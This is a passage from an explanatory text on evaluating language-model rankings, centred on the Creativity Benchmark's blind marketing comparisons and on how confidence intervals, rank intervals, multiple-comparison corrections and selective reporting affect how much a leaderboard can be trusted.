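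### A marketing benchmark

*Creativity Benchmark* applied the Bradley-Terry model to marketing ideas. Sixteen language models wrote insights of under ten words, and campaign ideas and "wild ideas" of under 50 words, for 100 brands such as Nike and IKEA. Then 678 people, mostly marketing and advertising professionals, made 11,012 comparisons without knowing which models they were judging. They could choose either response, call the two too similar, or skip the pair.

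DeepSeek Chat came first with a strength of 0.18, and GPT-3.5 Turbo came last with −0.27. The gap of 0.45 means the top model would beat the bottom one about 61% of the time (1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.45) ≈ 0.61).

Sixteen models make 120 pairs, so each pair was compared about 92 times on average. If the pairs were compared equally often and the votes were independent, the standard error of the gap between two models would be about 0.07, and sixteen equally good models would typically spread over about 0.18 by chance. The observed spread of 0.45 is much larger, so some of the models really did differ. But neighbors in the ranking were only 0.03 apart on average, so most of the exact positions mean little. The true uncertainty is somewhat greater than this estimate because each person cast about 16 votes, and one person's votes aren't fully independent.

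Rankings within subgroups are even less certain. GPT-4o led for insights, DeepSeek Chat for ideas and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for wild ideas. With a third of the votes for each type, chance alone would spread the scores of 16 equally good models over a range of about 0.32, so these leads could easily be accidental. Among non-binary participants, who cast only 128 votes, the scores ran from about −0.85 to 0.85. The researchers rightly attribute this wide range to the small sample. Taken literally, it would mean that the top model beat the bottom one 85% of the time.

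The 61% win rate may understate how much the models differed in creativity. If raters had chosen at random half the time, a real preference of 72% would have shown up as 61%. Differences in taste among raters would also pull the rate toward 50%. The task may also have made the models look alike, since it asked each model for a single concise sentence. A longer campaign plan would leave more room for differences.

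All three researchers work for Springboards, which sells an AI platform for advertising. Its press release, *World's first LLM benchmark for creativity finds AI tools are more similar* (2025), argues that there is no single best tool and that agencies need more efficient ways to test them. That conclusion suits the company's commercial interest, which could have influenced the choice of task and the emphasis on similarity, although the blind voting makes it harder for this interest to affect the data.

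### Replacing the professionals

The researchers also had three LLM judges compare the same pairs, using three sets of instructions. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie if its choice changed. The table shows the rank correlations between the judges' and the professionals' rankings of the models. Each range covers the three sets of instructions.

| Type of output | Claude 4 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
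|---|---|---|---|
| Insights | .31 to .33 | .17 to .52 | .04 to .14 |
| Ideas | .24 to .48 | .33 to .43 | .24 to .32 |
| Wild ideas | .60 to .63 | .41 to .57 | .27 to .34 |

With only 16 models, a correlation has to exceed about .50 to be statistically significant, and just five of the 27 do. Some of the disagreement comes from the professionals, whose ranking for each type is also noisy. If the true differences within each type were as large as those overall, even a perfect judge would reach a correlation of only about .80. Claude's results for wild ideas are therefore better than they look, but most of the others are still poor. The judges often placed OpenAI's o3 near the top, while the professionals placed it near the middle.

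Averaging ratings from several judges can help predict individual human choices. In Messing's Chatbot Arena data, a single judge's ratings matched the human voter's choice 67.0% of the time, while the average across three judges and five wordings matched it 72.5% of the time.

Standard creativity tests did not predict the marketing ranking well either. The models listed new uses for objects, explored imaginary situations, wrote stories and proposed practical inventions, and GPT-4o rated the results. Originality on these four tasks correlated with the professionals' ranking at .33, .13, .20 and .32. The correlations reported for flexibility and elaboration were close to zero.

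The paper describes this as partial transfer, but none of these correlations is distinguishable from zero with 16 models. The tests may measure a different kind of creativity from the one marketers want, or GPT-4o may have scored the test answers badly. The study can't separate the two explanations because no people rated those answers.

### What a choice leaves out

A head-to-head choice doesn't show whether either output is good. Choosing a mediocre slogan over a terrible one counts the same as choosing a brilliant slogan over a good one. *Creativity Benchmark* had no option for "both are poor", so a professional who would have rejected both ideas could only choose one, call them too similar, or skip. If every model improved by the same amount, the scores would stay the same.

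Choices also don't show how strong a preference is. If A's output is rated 0.2 points higher than B's in six comparisons out of ten and 2 points lower in the other four, A wins 60% of the time, but its average rating is 0.68 points lower. A user who needs to avoid even occasional very bad outputs should prefer B.

Leaving out draws can make a lead look larger than it was. The head-to-head win rates in *Creativity Benchmark* count only comparisons with a winner. If raters had called one pair in five too similar to choose between, a 61% win rate would mean they preferred the stronger model in only 49% of all comparisons. Evaluators could recover some of the lost information by adding a "both are poor" button and reporting how often people used each option, or by asking for an ordinary rating of the chosen output.

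### How to read a published ranking

Some rankings have no confidence intervals, and others have intervals that may leave out important sources of error. Messing reanalyzed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of AI agents that ranked 17 models. The published intervals covered only repeated runs of the same tasks, and they did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighboring models. After he allowed for the choice of tasks and software, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. An interval for a creativity ranking should cover new prompts, samples and raters, or the researchers should state which of these they held fixed.

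Two systems' scores can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. For example, the intervals 0.20 ± 0.10 and 0.05 ± 0.10 overlap, but if their errors are independent, the difference is 0.15 ± 0.14, which excludes zero. The interval for the difference can be narrower still when both systems answer the same prompts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports that, on a programming test with 164 questions, comparing two models question by question and averaging repeated answers reduced the smallest detectable difference from 11 percentage points to between two and four. Separate error bars for each system don't show this, so a leaderboard should also report the differences between pairs.

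A system's rank should be reported with its own interval, separate from the one for its score. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, calculate this interval by counting how many systems are significantly better and how many are significantly worse than the one being ranked. If a system is fourth out of 16, with two significantly better and five significantly worse, its true rank could be anywhere from third to 11th. In their simulations with tied systems, a common alternative based on resampling the data covered the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for their method.

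Comparing many systems also produces false discoveries. With 16 equally good systems and the usual 5% threshold, about six of the 120 pairs would look different by chance. Haase, Hanel and Pokutta used the Holm correction for their 14 models' scores on the Alternative Uses Task. Under this correction, with 91 pairs of models, the smallest p-value has to be below .05 ÷ 91, the next below .05 ÷ 90, and so on, until one fails. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) applies the same idea to ranks, using intervals meant to contain the true ranks of all the models at once.

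A correction can't account for unreported attempts. Messing cites evidence that Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before launch and that only the best score became public. Even if all 27 had been equally good, the highest score would have overstated that variant's quality. He estimates that, with the usual number of votes, this selection adds 10 points on the site's Elo scale when people vote and 41 points when one LLM judge with one prompt replaces them. The entire spread in *Creativity Benchmark* is about 78 points on that scale.

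A ranking can also stabilize before the scores do. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) compared speech generators and found that their order was close to the final one after 100 to 200 raters, but small gaps between adjacent systems were still uncertain. The study measured stability against the final ranking from the same data, so this check would not have detected a bias shared by all the raters.

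When two systems aren't significantly different, the confidence interval shows how large the difference could still be. In the example at the start, the measured gap is 0.3, but the true gap could plausibly be anything from a deficit of 0.27 to a lead of 0.87. This doesn't show that the systems are tied, and someone for whom half a point matters would need more data. If the interval had run from −0.05 to 0.05, that person could safely choose the cheaper system, provided the judge hadn't compressed the scores.
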